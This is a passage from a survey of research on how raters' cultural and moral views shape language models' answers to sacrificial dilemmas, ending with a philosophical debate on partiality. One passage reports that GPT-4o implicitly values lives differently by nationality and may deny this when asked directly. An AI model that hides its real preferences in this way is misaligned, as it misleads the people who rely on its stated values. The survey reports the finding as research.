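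No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. American participants rated even the most popular model highest no more than 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others. Chance alone would give about 25%.

Model rankings also varied by region. Compared with their overall ranks, Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences could be noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

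The simulations show that the choice of raters affects which model wins and who likes it. They are weaker evidence about training, because a panel could choose only from 21 existing models, whereas training can move a model gradually towards its raters. Participants also asked their own questions, so differences between groups may partly come from what people talked about. The researchers found that one model did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in ordinary ones.

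### When raters have nothing to disagree about

Changing the raters can't change a model if the answers they compare are all alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. The researchers had selected answers that expressed different values, including values that differ along the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map (traditional versus secular, and survival versus self-expression).

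People within every country differed widely in which values they preferred, but the English answers from the 21 language models that the researchers tested almost all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Those answers covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

This uniformity affects training data because developers usually have raters compare answers from the same kinds of models. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from a model, an average of 30% of the sets contained an answer that expressed survival values, and only 15% contained one that expressed traditional values. A rater with traditional values would therefore have no traditional answer to choose in about 85% of such comparisons.

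Zhang and colleagues then used PRISM, which they call the most diverse open preference dataset, to test whether training could move models towards each of the four values. They tried four methods, including DPO, and none worked well. The variety of PRISM's raters did not compensate for the answers being too similar, even though the answers came from 21 models.

To remedy this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer expressing survival values rose to 53%. With this instruction, one model was more useful than 21 models without it, and all four training methods did substantially better.

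The same problem could arise with moral advice. Suppose a user asks whether to let five strangers die to save his sister, and all the answers shown to raters recommend saving the five. Raters who would save the sister can only pick the answer with the kindest tone. If a developer recruited thousands of these raters, the model might learn to sound kinder but still recommend saving the strangers.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. It includes samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers could measure disagreement more reliably than with three raters per item. Researchers could also use the data to run a version of Ali and colleagues' experiment that compares countries, if people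 in different countries judged enough of the same answers.

### Methods that keep raters separate

Every model that Ali and colleagues trained merges its raters' judgments. Several other methods keep the judgments of individuals or groups separate for longer, so that developers can see the disagreement and decide how to handle it.

The most detailed approach models each rater. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each theme, an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing the virtue (such as care), the opposing vice (such as harm) or neither. Three to eight annotators labelled each tweet, and they often disagreed.

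Ren and colleagues started with BERT, a small language model from 2018 that turns a text into a list of numbers. They added an *annotator layer*, a set of numbers that adjusts the prediction for each person. In the simpler version, each annotator has three numbers, which make each of the three labels more or less likely whatever the tweet says. This version can represent someone who sees harm in every tweet. In the fuller version, each annotator has 771 numbers, so the adjustment can depend on what the tweet says.

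The researchers scored how well the models predicted individual annotators' labels, on a scale from 0 to 100 that weights rare and common labels equally. Without an annotator layer, the model scored 62.6. The simple layer raised this to 66.8 and the full layer to 72.8. The full layer gained most on purity (16.6 points) and authority (14.0), where annotators agreed less than on care and fairness.

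A gain of this kind was likely, because a model that isn't given the annotator's identity has to make the same prediction for everyone, and must be wrong about somebody whenever people disagree. But the layer could improve predictions for new tweets only if individuals differed in stable ways, rather than through random slips. Some of the gain may have come from information about topics, because some groups of annotators had few or no tweets in common, so an annotator's identity might also have indicated what a tweet was about.

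These annotators also identified the moral themes in a text rather than judging what anyone ought to do. The layer contains numbers only for the 23 people in the data, so it cannot predict a new person's labels without already having some from them.

Demographic information might help predict the judgments of new people, but the evidence is mixed. Ren and colleagues cite research in which the benefit came mostly from learning about individuals, not from patterns shared within demographic groups. Agis Lerner and colleagues cite a hate speech study in which annotators' demographics greatly improved predictions of individual judgments. Knowing only a rater's country may therefore help a developer a lot or very little, depending on the task.

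When a system can predict how individual raters would judge a case, developers still have to decide how to combine the predictions. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed *jury learning*, in which a developer specifies who should sit on a jury and the system predicts how its members would vote. In the earlier example with four strangers at stake, 88% of group A and 12% of group B would save the strangers. A jury with eight members from A and four from B would give the strangers about 63% of the votes on average. With four members from A and eight from B, the share would fall to about 37%, and the developer could make this change without retraining the system.

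A jury has much the same effect as reweighting the pool of raters, and the same limits, but users and critics can see its composition.

Agis Lerner and colleagues tried a simpler combination, in which the classifiers for the different groups each got one vote, regardless of how many labels they had learned from. They compared this vote with a single classifier trained on everyone's labels, testing how well each predicted the labels of 24 finer groups, such as older White Republican women. The vote was significantly better for nine groups and significantly worse for none. However, the improvement might not come from fairer representation. Several classifiers voting together often beat one, because their errors partly cancel out. Comparing the group vote with a vote among classifiers trained on random subsets of the labels would show how much of the gain comes from separating the groups.

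MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses several reward models and trains the chatbot to make the lowest group's score as high as possible, so a large group can't outvote a small one. This rule is difficult to apply to trade-offs because comparisons show how much more a group values one outcome than another, but not whether one group's score of 3 is better or worse than another group's score of 3.

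In the case of the four strangers, group A prefers saving the strangers by a utility gap of 2, and group B prefers saving the close person by the same amount. If developers set the score for saving the close person to zero in both groups, saving the strangers scores +2 for A and −2 for B, so the worst-off group does better if the boat saves the close person. If they instead set the score for saving the strangers to zero, the worst-off group does better if the boat saves the strangers. Developers can't tell from the data which zero is right, and the sizes of the groups don't affect the result.

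Developers can also ask people for principles instead of ratings. In constitutional AI, a language model judges which answers best follow a written list of principles, and those judgments replace human comparisons. Ali and colleagues object that such a list fixes the values in advance and bypasses disagreement. In 2023, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project responded to part of this concern by taking principles from the public, and OpenAI's collective alignment work in 2025 also sought public input on how its models should behave. The choice of participants still matters, because they propose the principles and vote on them.

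PRISM gives a reason to expect principles and ratings to produce different results. Before talking to the models, participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and agreement with their own values, but these statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may have caused some of the mismatch.

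Principles can also be too vague to settle a trade-off. A public vote might approve both "value every life equally" and "respect family bonds" by large majorities, but the voters would not have decided how many strangers' lives outweigh a sister's. The language model that applies the principles would have to supply that number, most likely from patterns in its training text.

### The missing experiment on sacrifice and distance

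The evidence that rater composition affects a model comes from experiments on toxicity, fairness in moderation, the moral themes of tweets and general preferences between chatbot answers. These tasks are quite unlike a choice between one life and five. None of the experiments trained models on different countries' answers to such sacrificial dilemmas, or on judgments about people at different social or physical distances.

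An experiment to fill this gap could start from the finding that Americans are more willing than Chinese people to flip the switch. Models trained on individual choices from random samples in the two countries should show a similar difference. If they don't, the training method is losing the difference, and failing to find an effect of distance would be weak evidence that distance has no effect.

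The researchers would then give people in both countries the same new dilemmas, varying the lone victim's social and physical distance independently. They would also vary the number of people on the other side, so that they could estimate an exchange rate. Each dilemma would have the same number of raters from each country. Some raters should be able to choose to treat both sides equally, since Bigman and Gray found that this option greatly changes people's answers.

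For each country, the researchers would train a language model and a small model with readable weights, starting each type of model from the same point every time. They would keep every individual choice instead of taking a majority vote. If raters compare written answers, some answers must defend saving the relative and others saving the strangers. Otherwise, the problem that Zhang and colleagues found would hide the effect.

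To test whether the gap arose by chance, the researchers could shuffle the country labels among the raters 19 times and train a new pair of models after each shuffle. By luck alone, the real labels would give a larger gap than all 19 shuffles only one time in 20. This test would account for chance differences in who took part, which the comparison across seven models did not.

The main outcome would be the number of strangers at which each model stops saving the relative. The researchers would compare this number with the number at which the model stops saving a lone stranger, and would compare results for near and far victims. They could then distinguish a difference in general willingness to sacrifice from a difference in partiality. People in both countries should also rate both models' advice, so that the result doesn't depend on a language model's standards.

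Finally, researchers could mix the two countries' raters in several proportions, such as 80:20, 50:50 and 20:80. This would show whether a trained model's exchange rate changes gradually with the mixture, as the mean of the raters' rates does, or stays fixed and then jumps, as it would under a noiseless majority vote.

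## Comparisons of finished models with human populations

Researchers can rarely retrain a commercial chatbot, but they can give the finished model dilemmas that people have already answered and compare the two sets of choices. This shows whose choices the model's answers resemble. It doesn't easily show why, because the model has learned from much more than its raters.

### Measuring a model as one would measure a person

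The researcher puts thousands of dilemmas to the model, records which option it picks, and analyses the answers in the same way as people's. For Moral Machine dilemmas, the result is a profile of nine numbers, one for the effect of each attribute. If the model's numbers are m₁ to m₉ and those of a human population are h₁ to h₉, the distance between them is

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

If the gaps on all the attributes were the same size, a distance of 0.9 would mean a gap of 0.3 on each. The human numbers can come from one country or the whole world.

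A model can score worse on this measure for being consistent. The effect of age among the site's visitors was 0.49 in favour of the young. A model that always spared the young would have an effect of 1, which is 0.51 away from the visitors' effect. A model that ignored age would have an effect of 0, which is 0.49 away. The second model therefore counts as slightly closer to people, even though the first picks the majority's option every time.

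### Fifty-two models and the Moral Machine

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) ran this test on 52 models, the newest from late 2024. Each model answered between 5,000 and 50,000 randomly generated dilemmas. The study compared every model with the pooled answers of visitors from all countries, so its results don't show which country a model resembles most.

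Versions of GPT-4 came closest to people, at distances of 0.6 to 0.8. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-source ones, but open-source models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9. Larger open-source models tended to be closer to people (a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance), with clear exceptions. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a distance of 0.8, but its successor of the same size was at 1.6.

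Even 0.9 is a considerable distance. In the data from Awad and colleagues, the most different countries were about 0.2 apart on saving more lives and 0.4 apart on saving humans over pets. By this rough comparison, a typical proprietary model differed from the average human profile about as much as the most different countries did from each other.

Many models had the same preferences as people, but stronger ones. GPT-4 chose to save humans over pets, and more lives over fewer, more than 95% of the time (effects above 0.9), compared with about 80% for people (about 0.6). It also favoured pedestrians over passengers much more strongly than people did (0.5, against 0.1). A few models had opposite preferences. Claude 3 Opus, for example, favoured passengers over pedestrians and people of low status over people of high status.

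Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the strong emphasis on saving more lives comes from Western individualistic and utilitarian values in the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that a model which always gives the more likely answer will look more extreme than the people it learned from, as in the earlier 80:20 pool.

### Whether the language of the question changes the answer

If a model had absorbed the moral views of each language's speakers, it should answer a dilemma posed in Japanese more as Japanese speakers would. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 car dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models. They began each answer for the model with words saying that the car "should save…", so that it would make a clear choice. They presented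 each pair of options in both orders.

One study compared six of the models' moral preferences with those of people in the countries where each language is spoken, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2.45 (opposite extremes). Only three models, all versions of Llama 3, had an average distance below 0.6. GPT-4o mini was the furthest from people, largely because it gave nearly the same answer every time. The number of people who speak a language mostly made no difference to how well a model matched them. For Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the distance was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

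The answers changed with the language. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to animals in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages. But the groups of languages that drew similar answers don't look much like cultural groups, since one contained English, Finnish and Chinese.

The distances can't show whether using a language brings the model's answers closer to those of its speakers. A model that gave identical answers in every language would still score differently in each, because the people it is compared with differ. A better test would check whether the model's answers in Japanese are closer to Japanese people's answers than its answers in English are.

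*Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) used everyday conflicts instead. It asked five models for verdicts, in both English and Chinese, on 847 posts from the Reddit forum where users judge who was in the wrong. The models were more lenient than the forum. Their majority verdict excused 36% of the people the forum had blamed, and blamed only 10% of those the forum had excused.

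DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 were even more lenient in Chinese. Their rate of blaming fell by over 20% on posts where the forum had blamed the writer, while Claude 4.0 Sonnet's verdicts stayed about the same. Without verdicts from Chinese readers, nobody can say whether this brought the models closer to Chinese opinion. DeepSeek R1 also translated the posts, so gentler wording in its translations might explain part of the change.

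### Robots and the order of countries

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) come closer to testing whether models follow cultural differences. They gave language models the role of a robot deciding whom to help first. In one scenario, a hotel robot can evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. In others, the robot must choose between a child and a grandparent, or between a chief executive and a homeless patient. The audit used only text, not a physical robot. Ng and Kasneci also cite Vida and colleagues, who gave models the Moral Machine's car dilemmas in ten languages.

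The audit covered four models from 2024 and early 2025, and paired the United States with English, China with Chinese, Japan with Japanese and Mexico with Spanish. Each model answered every version of every scenario 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions. Ng and Kasneci checked whether the models' answers ranked the countries in the same order as the Moral Machine data. For example, American visitors to the Moral Machine preferred saving more lives much more strongly than Japanese visitors did, so a model that follows the human pattern should help the larger group more often in English than in Japanese.

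They scored the match with *Kendall's tau*:

τ = (pairs of countries in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect match would score 1, a complete reversal −1, and a model that ignored the country 0. Across 864 pairs, the score was 0.086. Mistral Large scored 0.315, and the other three models scored between −0.05 and 0.07. Ties contributed to the low scores, because two countries with identical results can't be in the right order. In about half of the tests, a model gave the same answer all 100 times.

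The simplest prompts, which changed the language without naming a country, scored 0.051. They are the closest test of the question about language. Telling the model which country it was in left the score unchanged. The score rose to 0.319 only when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and described local tendencies, which revealed part of the answer.

These results are less certain because the more numerous, younger or higher-status party was always the first option. A habit of picking the first option would therefore distort them. The researchers checked for this by subtracting the same small amount from every result. That check can't detect a habit that is stronger in one language than another, which is the kind that would change the order of countries.

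The human data are also about deaths in car crashes, and people in the four countries may not differ in the same way about who should get help first. If Japanese and American hotel guests would agree about an evacuation, a model that treated them alike would be correct. To settle this, researchers would need to put the robot scenarios to people in those countries.

The models differed greatly. On dilemmas about status written in American English, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person first 3% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so 90% of the time. The choice of model could therefore matter far more to people waiting for help than which country they are in.

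### Exchange rates between lives in different countries

The most widely discussed figures come from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and two universities. They showed GPT-4o two outcomes at a time and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, such as saving a certain number of people from one country. They then fitted a curve for each country X:

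U(N people from X) = a × ln N + b

The logarithm means that each doubling of the number of people adds the same amount of utility. An exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two countries' curves give equal utility. If both curves have the same slope a, the number of Americans worth one Japanese person is

e^((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. If asked directly, it may deny that it prefers any country's people.

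The exchange rate is very sensitive to the slope, a. For a rate of 10, the difference in b divided by a must be about 2.3. If a is 1 and the difference in utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose one Japanese person over one American 99% of the time. If a is 0.1 and the standard deviation is still 1, a difference in b of only 0.23 gives the same rate, but the model would choose the Japanese person just 59% of the time. A mild preference can therefore produce a large exchange rate when the model's choices hardly depend on the number of people saved.

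The question is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify that the people in the other option will die, so a model could be choosing the better of two pieces of news. News of a rescue in a country with poor hospitals might seem better because fewer patients there would otherwise survive, without implying that their lives are worth more. When a critic reran the GPT-4o experiment with options that also stated who would die, the rate fell from 6.2 American lives for each Japanese life to 1.7.

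Later work has extended the method to newer models. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium used a similar procedure and reported that Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that valued lives about equally across race and sex. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has a single set of exchange rates. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the choices either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing.

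The broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that treated one life as worth two others while writing an essay might treat it as worth about five while writing a Reddit post. *Utility Engineering* had found that values stayed stable when the questions were translated or rephrased, but it had not varied the task. For current models, a single figure such as "10 to 1" therefore depends on the task used to measure it.

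### Relatives, compatriots and nearby victims

None of these comparisons varied how closely the victim was related to the user or how far away the victim was. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* does study models' answers to dilemmas involving relationships, but a preference for relatives in such a test would not by itself show what caused that preference.

If a model's compatriots are the people of its developer's country, the little evidence available does not suggest that models favour their compatriots. GPT-4o, made by an American company, gave American lives a low value. Trhlik and colleagues also asked models subjective questions, such as which of two countries had the better atmosphere or the more interesting culture. Models from France, China and the United States all tended to choose countries in the Global South.

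Users may care more about whether a chatbot favours people from the country where they live, or people near them. A test for this partiality would have to state where both the user and the victims are.

### Why a resemblance does not reveal its cause

A model's answers may be closer to those of Americans than to anyone else's because its raters were American. They could also be closer because its pretraining text was largely American, its developer wrote American principles for it, or the researcher asked the questions in English. Any of these alone could produce the resemblance.

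Pretraining is a serious alternative explanation to the choice of raters, because models from different developers resemble one another. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found similar value profiles in models from American and Chinese companies, and repeated its questions in Chinese to check that using English had not caused the similarity. If those companies employed raters with different views, the similarity would suggest that the raters had little influence. But the companies may have employed similar raters, and they rarely disclose who their raters were.

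Close agreement between models and people does not show what caused it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of human raters on 88% to 89% of 500 short cases. The raters and models also chose reasons from a list of ten principles, such as harm or respect. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap in reasons for everyday wrongs was 0.35 between people and models, 0.42 among people, and 0.69 among the leading models. The greater similarity among models is consistent with a shared origin other than these raters, though the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

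Developers' written principles could also override the raters' preferences. If a company instructs its model to value all lives equally, the model's exchange rates may be close to 1 even if every rater favoured compatriots. A test of the finished model would not reveal that preference.

Refusals also distort the comparison. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3 refused to answer 12.1% of their dilemmas and that newer models refused far more often. The models usually answered dilemmas about humans versus pets or the number of lives, but avoided those about gender. The weight estimated for gender is therefore based only on the dilemmas a model answered, which may not be typical.

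Changing a question's wording can shift a model's answers more than people's answers differ between countries. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier trolley study on four OpenAI models, then compared the original question with three versions designed to remove known problems with it. Answers differed by 69 to 100 percentage points depending on the wording. By comparison, random samples of Americans and Chinese differed by 29 points on the switch dilemma. The paper argues that no wording is neutral, so researchers can't just pick the correct one. Jin and colleagues found more stable answers when they paraphrased their car dilemmas for two Llama models, which gave the same answer to at least four of five versions 75.9% of the time.

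### Comparisons that narrow the causes down

Researchers can isolate some of these causes by changing one of them and holding the others fixed.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with different tasks or wordings | All of its training | The prompt |
| One model, with several independent translations into one language | Its training and the language | The translation |
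| One model, with and without its tendency to refuse | Pretraining and most of the tuning | Refusal training |
| A base model and its tuned version | Pretraining text | Some part of the tuning |
| Two copies tuned on different groups' ratings of the same items | Everything except the raters | The raters |

A *base model* has been trained on its pretraining text but not yet tuned to behave as an assistant. Suppose a base model will sacrifice one close person only to save at least four strangers, while its tuned version will do so to save at least two. The tuning must have caused the change. If the base model's threshold were already two, tuning would not be needed to explain the tuned model's threshold. Tuning might still have affected it, for example if the raters' judgments raised the threshold and the developer's principles lowered it again.

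Comparing a base model with its tuned version requires care, because a base model continues a text instead of answering a question. Both models would need the same prompt, perhaps with the answer already begun, as in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Tuning also combines several influences, including example answers, ratings and written principles. To separate their effects, developers would have to save a copy of the model after each stage and give every copy the same dilemmas.

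In one of the narrower comparisons, Jin and colleagues altered four open models to weaken their tendency to refuse, and the models' answers moved closer to people's. Refusal training had therefore hidden or changed some of the models' preferences. Raters could still have had an influence, since developers may use ratings to teach a model when to refuse.

Successive releases of the same product offer weaker evidence about tuning. Ahmad and Takemoto found that one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians (an effect of −0.7) and that the next favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). GPT-4's preferences barely changed over several updates in the same tests. Gemini's reversal shows that a developer can overturn a trade-off between versions, perhaps without intending to. But Google could have changed the training text, the raters, the principles or several of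 these at once, and the test can't show which change caused the reversal.

Developers can also change a model's trade-offs on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues tuned a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside the training examples. Pretraining therefore doesn't permanently fix a model's values. But only a chatbot's developer has its earlier copies and the records of who rated what, and without them an outsider can't tell how much of a given exchange rate came from the raters.

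## Whether an AI should learn its raters' partiality

Suppose a developer could prove that a model values one relative as much as three strangers because its raters do. The developer would still have to decide whether to keep that exchange rate. One argument for keeping it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People whom a system affects should have a say in the values it follows.
2. Raters' moral judgments express that say.
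3. The system should follow a fair aggregate of what people express.
4. Therefore, the system should follow a fair aggregate of its raters' judgments, including their partiality.

The first premise seems right, within limits. A city's residents might reasonably vote on where to put ambulance stations, but few people would accept a vote to leave one minority without ambulances. Under this premise, everyone affected gets a say, including outsiders, whom partiality harms most. If a rescue system puts its raters' compatriots first, the foreigners it reaches last have at least as strong a claim to a say as the raters do.

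The second premise is weaker. Voters know that their votes will choose a government, but raters may have no idea what a developer will do with their answers. In their critique of Delphi, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out that crowdworkers neither control nor know about the new judgments that a model derives from theirs. A woman who says she would save her brother may mean only that a sister is allowed to, and she hasn't said that a machine should put her brother, or brothers in general, first.

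Developers could fix part of this by recruiting the people affected and explaining how they will use the answers. The judgments they collected would then be sincere and informed, but many would be partial. Whether developers should follow those judgments depends partly on whether partiality is ever defensible.

### The case that distance does not matter

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that distance makes no moral difference. He was writing about people in East Bengal who were dying from lack of food, shelter and medical care. His main premise is that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. This explains why someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. The premise does not depend on distance, so it applies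 equally to a child thousands of miles away.

Singer accepted that people are more likely to help someone nearby, but denied that this shows they ought to help that person rather than someone farther away. He also accepted that a helper may know better what a nearby person needs. That reason depends on knowledge rather than distance, and he thought fast communication and transport had largely removed it.

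The pond does not prove the premise, because it fits equally well with a narrower principle that people must rescue those near them and may do less for everyone else. Impartialists therefore often add that intuitions about distance are unreliable. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argued similarly about the intuition against pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley. For most of human history, people could harm each other only at close range, so humans evolved strong feelings against doing that and none about flipping a switch. The same reasoning extends to distant victims, whom our ancestors could neither see nor help. Our stronger feelings about people nearby would have evolved whether or not distance matters morally, so they are poor evidence that it does.

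Philosophers call these evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, hold that such arguments constrain any solution to the problem of giving AI systems the right values. If that is right, a developer might have grounds to discount some of what raters say.

It is hard to limit this argument to partiality. People's sympathy for the child in the pond presumably evolved too, so if an evolutionary origin discredits every feeling, it also discredits that sympathy. Singer replied that some judgments, such as the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, come from reason rather than evolved emotion. But a partialist could say that a parent's duty to a child is also known by reason.

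The psychological evidence supports Singer's view more on physical distance than on relationships. Nagel and Waldmann found that distance by itself did not change people's sense of obligation, so there may be no widespread intuition that distance matters for Singer to explain. Partiality towards family and friends is more stable, and in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, most of it seemed to reflect what people thought was morally right. An impartialist has to say that these people are wrong about morality, and can't attribute their answers to a temptation they would reject.

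### Defences of partiality

Frances Kamm argues in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) that physical distance itself is morally relevant. She agrees that a nearby pond and a famine abroad differ in too many ways for comparing them to prove much, so she builds matched cases. In one pair, a visitor to a foreign country is the only person who can save a drowning child, by putting $500 into a machine that sets off rescue equipment. The child is close by in one version and far away in the other. Kamm thinks the duty is stronger when the child is near. Both children are foreigners and both rescues work the same way, so neither nationality nor effectiveness can explain the difference.

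Kamm's argument relies on readers sharing that judgment, and the participants in Nagel and Waldmann's experiments apparently did not. She could reply that careful reflection on a few exact cases is worth more than quick answers from many people. But a developer who accepts that reply has given up on copying ordinary raters. Kamm's claim is also modest, since a person can have a stronger duty to the near child and still have a serious duty to the distant one.

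In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler defends special obligations to people we have relationships with. He argues that part of valuing a friendship for its own sake is seeing the friend's needs as reasons to act that a stranger's needs don't provide. On this view, a relationship creates special responsibilities if the people in it have good reason to value it. Scheffler also takes seriously what he calls the *distributive objection*, that people in close relationships already benefit from them and special responsibilities give them a further advantage over outsiders.

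In earlier work, Scheffler proposed that people may give their own concerns a certain multiple of the weight those concerns would have from an impartial standpoint. If the multiple is three, a man may save his sister instead of two strangers, but he may also save the strangers. A dataset of choices can't represent that both are permitted. It records only that most raters saved the sister, and a model fitted to it learns that saving her is the better outcome. The model might then advise a man against a sacrifice that Scheffler's view permits.

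The Confucian tradition offers an older defence. Mencius, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BCE, criticised the followers of Mozi, who taught that people should care about everyone equally. He asked whether one of them really believed that a man loves a neighbour's baby as much as his brother's. But Mencius also thought that anyone who saw any child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and he urged people to extend the care they show their own elders and children to those of other families. In this view, people care more about their relatives but should also care about strangers. A model that learned only to rank relatives above strangers would miss the concern for strangers.

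Mozi's argument for impartial care applies well to machines. He imagined a man about to leave on a dangerous journey, who must entrust his parents, wife and children to one of two friends. One cares for other people's families as he does for his own, and the other looks after only his own. Mozi thought everyone would choose the first friend, even people who reject impartial care in theory. A partialist may object that the man would prefer a third friend, who favours the man's family above all others. Someone hiring a private caretaker could make that choice, but a whole city choosing one rescue service could not, because the service can't put every family first.

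### Machines without relatives

A mother is morally permitted to save her own child before two others because the child is hers, but a lifeguard who knows none of the three children has no such permission. Philosophers call the mother's reason *agent-relative*, meaning that it depends on who is acting. An AI that directs a rescue service has no personal relationship with anyone in the water, so if it copied the mother's choice, it would lack the reason that justified hers. Partialists can therefore agree with impartialists that the system should treat the three children alike.

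What a model learns from partial judgments may not even be partiality towards relatives. Imagine an island where developers train a model to direct the lifeboat. The raters are all islanders, and the cases ask each of them whether to save a sister or two strangers. The sisters are all islanders and the strangers are mostly tourists. Raters usually save the sister. Two rules fit these answers:

- relatives of the agent count more
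- people like the raters count more

If the lifeboat can reach either one islander or two tourists, it goes to the tourists under the first rule, because it is related to nobody in the water. Under the second rule, it may go to the islander. The rules also lead to different advice when a tourist asks a chatbot trained on the same data whether she may save her brother instead of two islanders. Under the first rule the chatbot answers that she may, and under the second it advises her to save the islanders.

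Few partialists would defend the second rule, which turns each rater's loyalty to a particular person into a general preference for the raters' own group. A model could easily learn it by accident, because the two features occur together in the data, as nearness and friendship did in the earlier example. To separate them, developers would need cases where the agent is a tourist with relatives of her own, and cases where an islander must choose between people unrelated to her.

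An AI assistant that manages one family's affairs has something like a relationship with that family. It resembles a lawyer or a nanny, whose job allows them to put a client first. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and Franklin argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. By this test, an assistant could book the last seats on an ordinary ferry for its user's children, but the system that fills the lifeboats could not favour them. A chatbot giving advice has a different role, and can tell a mother that she may save her own child first without itself giving that child priority.

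Role-based partiality still disadvantages outsiders. If rich families have far more capable assistants than poor ones, Scheffler's distributive objection is stronger against the assistants' partiality than against human friendships, because money would buy more effective loyalty.

### Which question raters should answer

If a machine's position differs from a mother's, what raters would do in her place may be the wrong question to ask them. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people's answers depend on whether the decision belongs to a person, a machine or the people who program the machine. They recruited 1,002 American adults, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity. In their scenario, four miners are on a runaway train that will hit a wall and kill them. Diverting it onto a side rail will save them but kill another miner.

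Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stands at the switch. In the second, an advanced repair robot does. The other two add that the company's engineers programmed the robot, and participants answered questions about the robot in one and about the engineers in the other. Participants said whether diverting the train, or programming the robot to divert it, was permissible, and whether the agent should do it.

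| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot's action by 9.2 percentage points when the question was whether the action was permissible (p = 0.029), and by 10.4 points when it was what the robot should do (p = 0.008). Yet both robots do the same thing, and someone had obviously programmed the first one too. The largest gap, 13.4 points, was between what the robot should do when the engineers weren't mentioned and what the engineers should program it to do (p = 0.001).

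The difference between human actors and human designers is less certain. Approval was about 8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman on both questions, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.058. Chen and Xie conclude that people judge the repairman and the robot much alike, but with about 250 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a difference of up to about 8 points between those two. All the participants were American. The description did not say whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on examples, and people may judge these methods differently.

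A majority vote would hide these differences, as it would the gap between Americans and Chinese. Under the logistic rule, the utility advantage of diverting the train falls from about 1.3 when raters judge what the robot should do to about 0.6 when they judge what its engineers should do. A model fitted to individual choices from the same population would therefore learn about half as strong a preference for saving the larger group when the question is about the engineers rather than the robot.

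Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may find programming a robot harder to accept because it turns one tragic choice into a standing policy, or they may object to leaving such decisions to machines at all. Participants' written reasons give the second explanation some support: 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot with no mention of its programmers. But only 5.6% of those who judged the engineers mainly raised this objection, though approval was about as low in that group. A language model sorted the reasons into themes, and the researchers call this analysis tentative.

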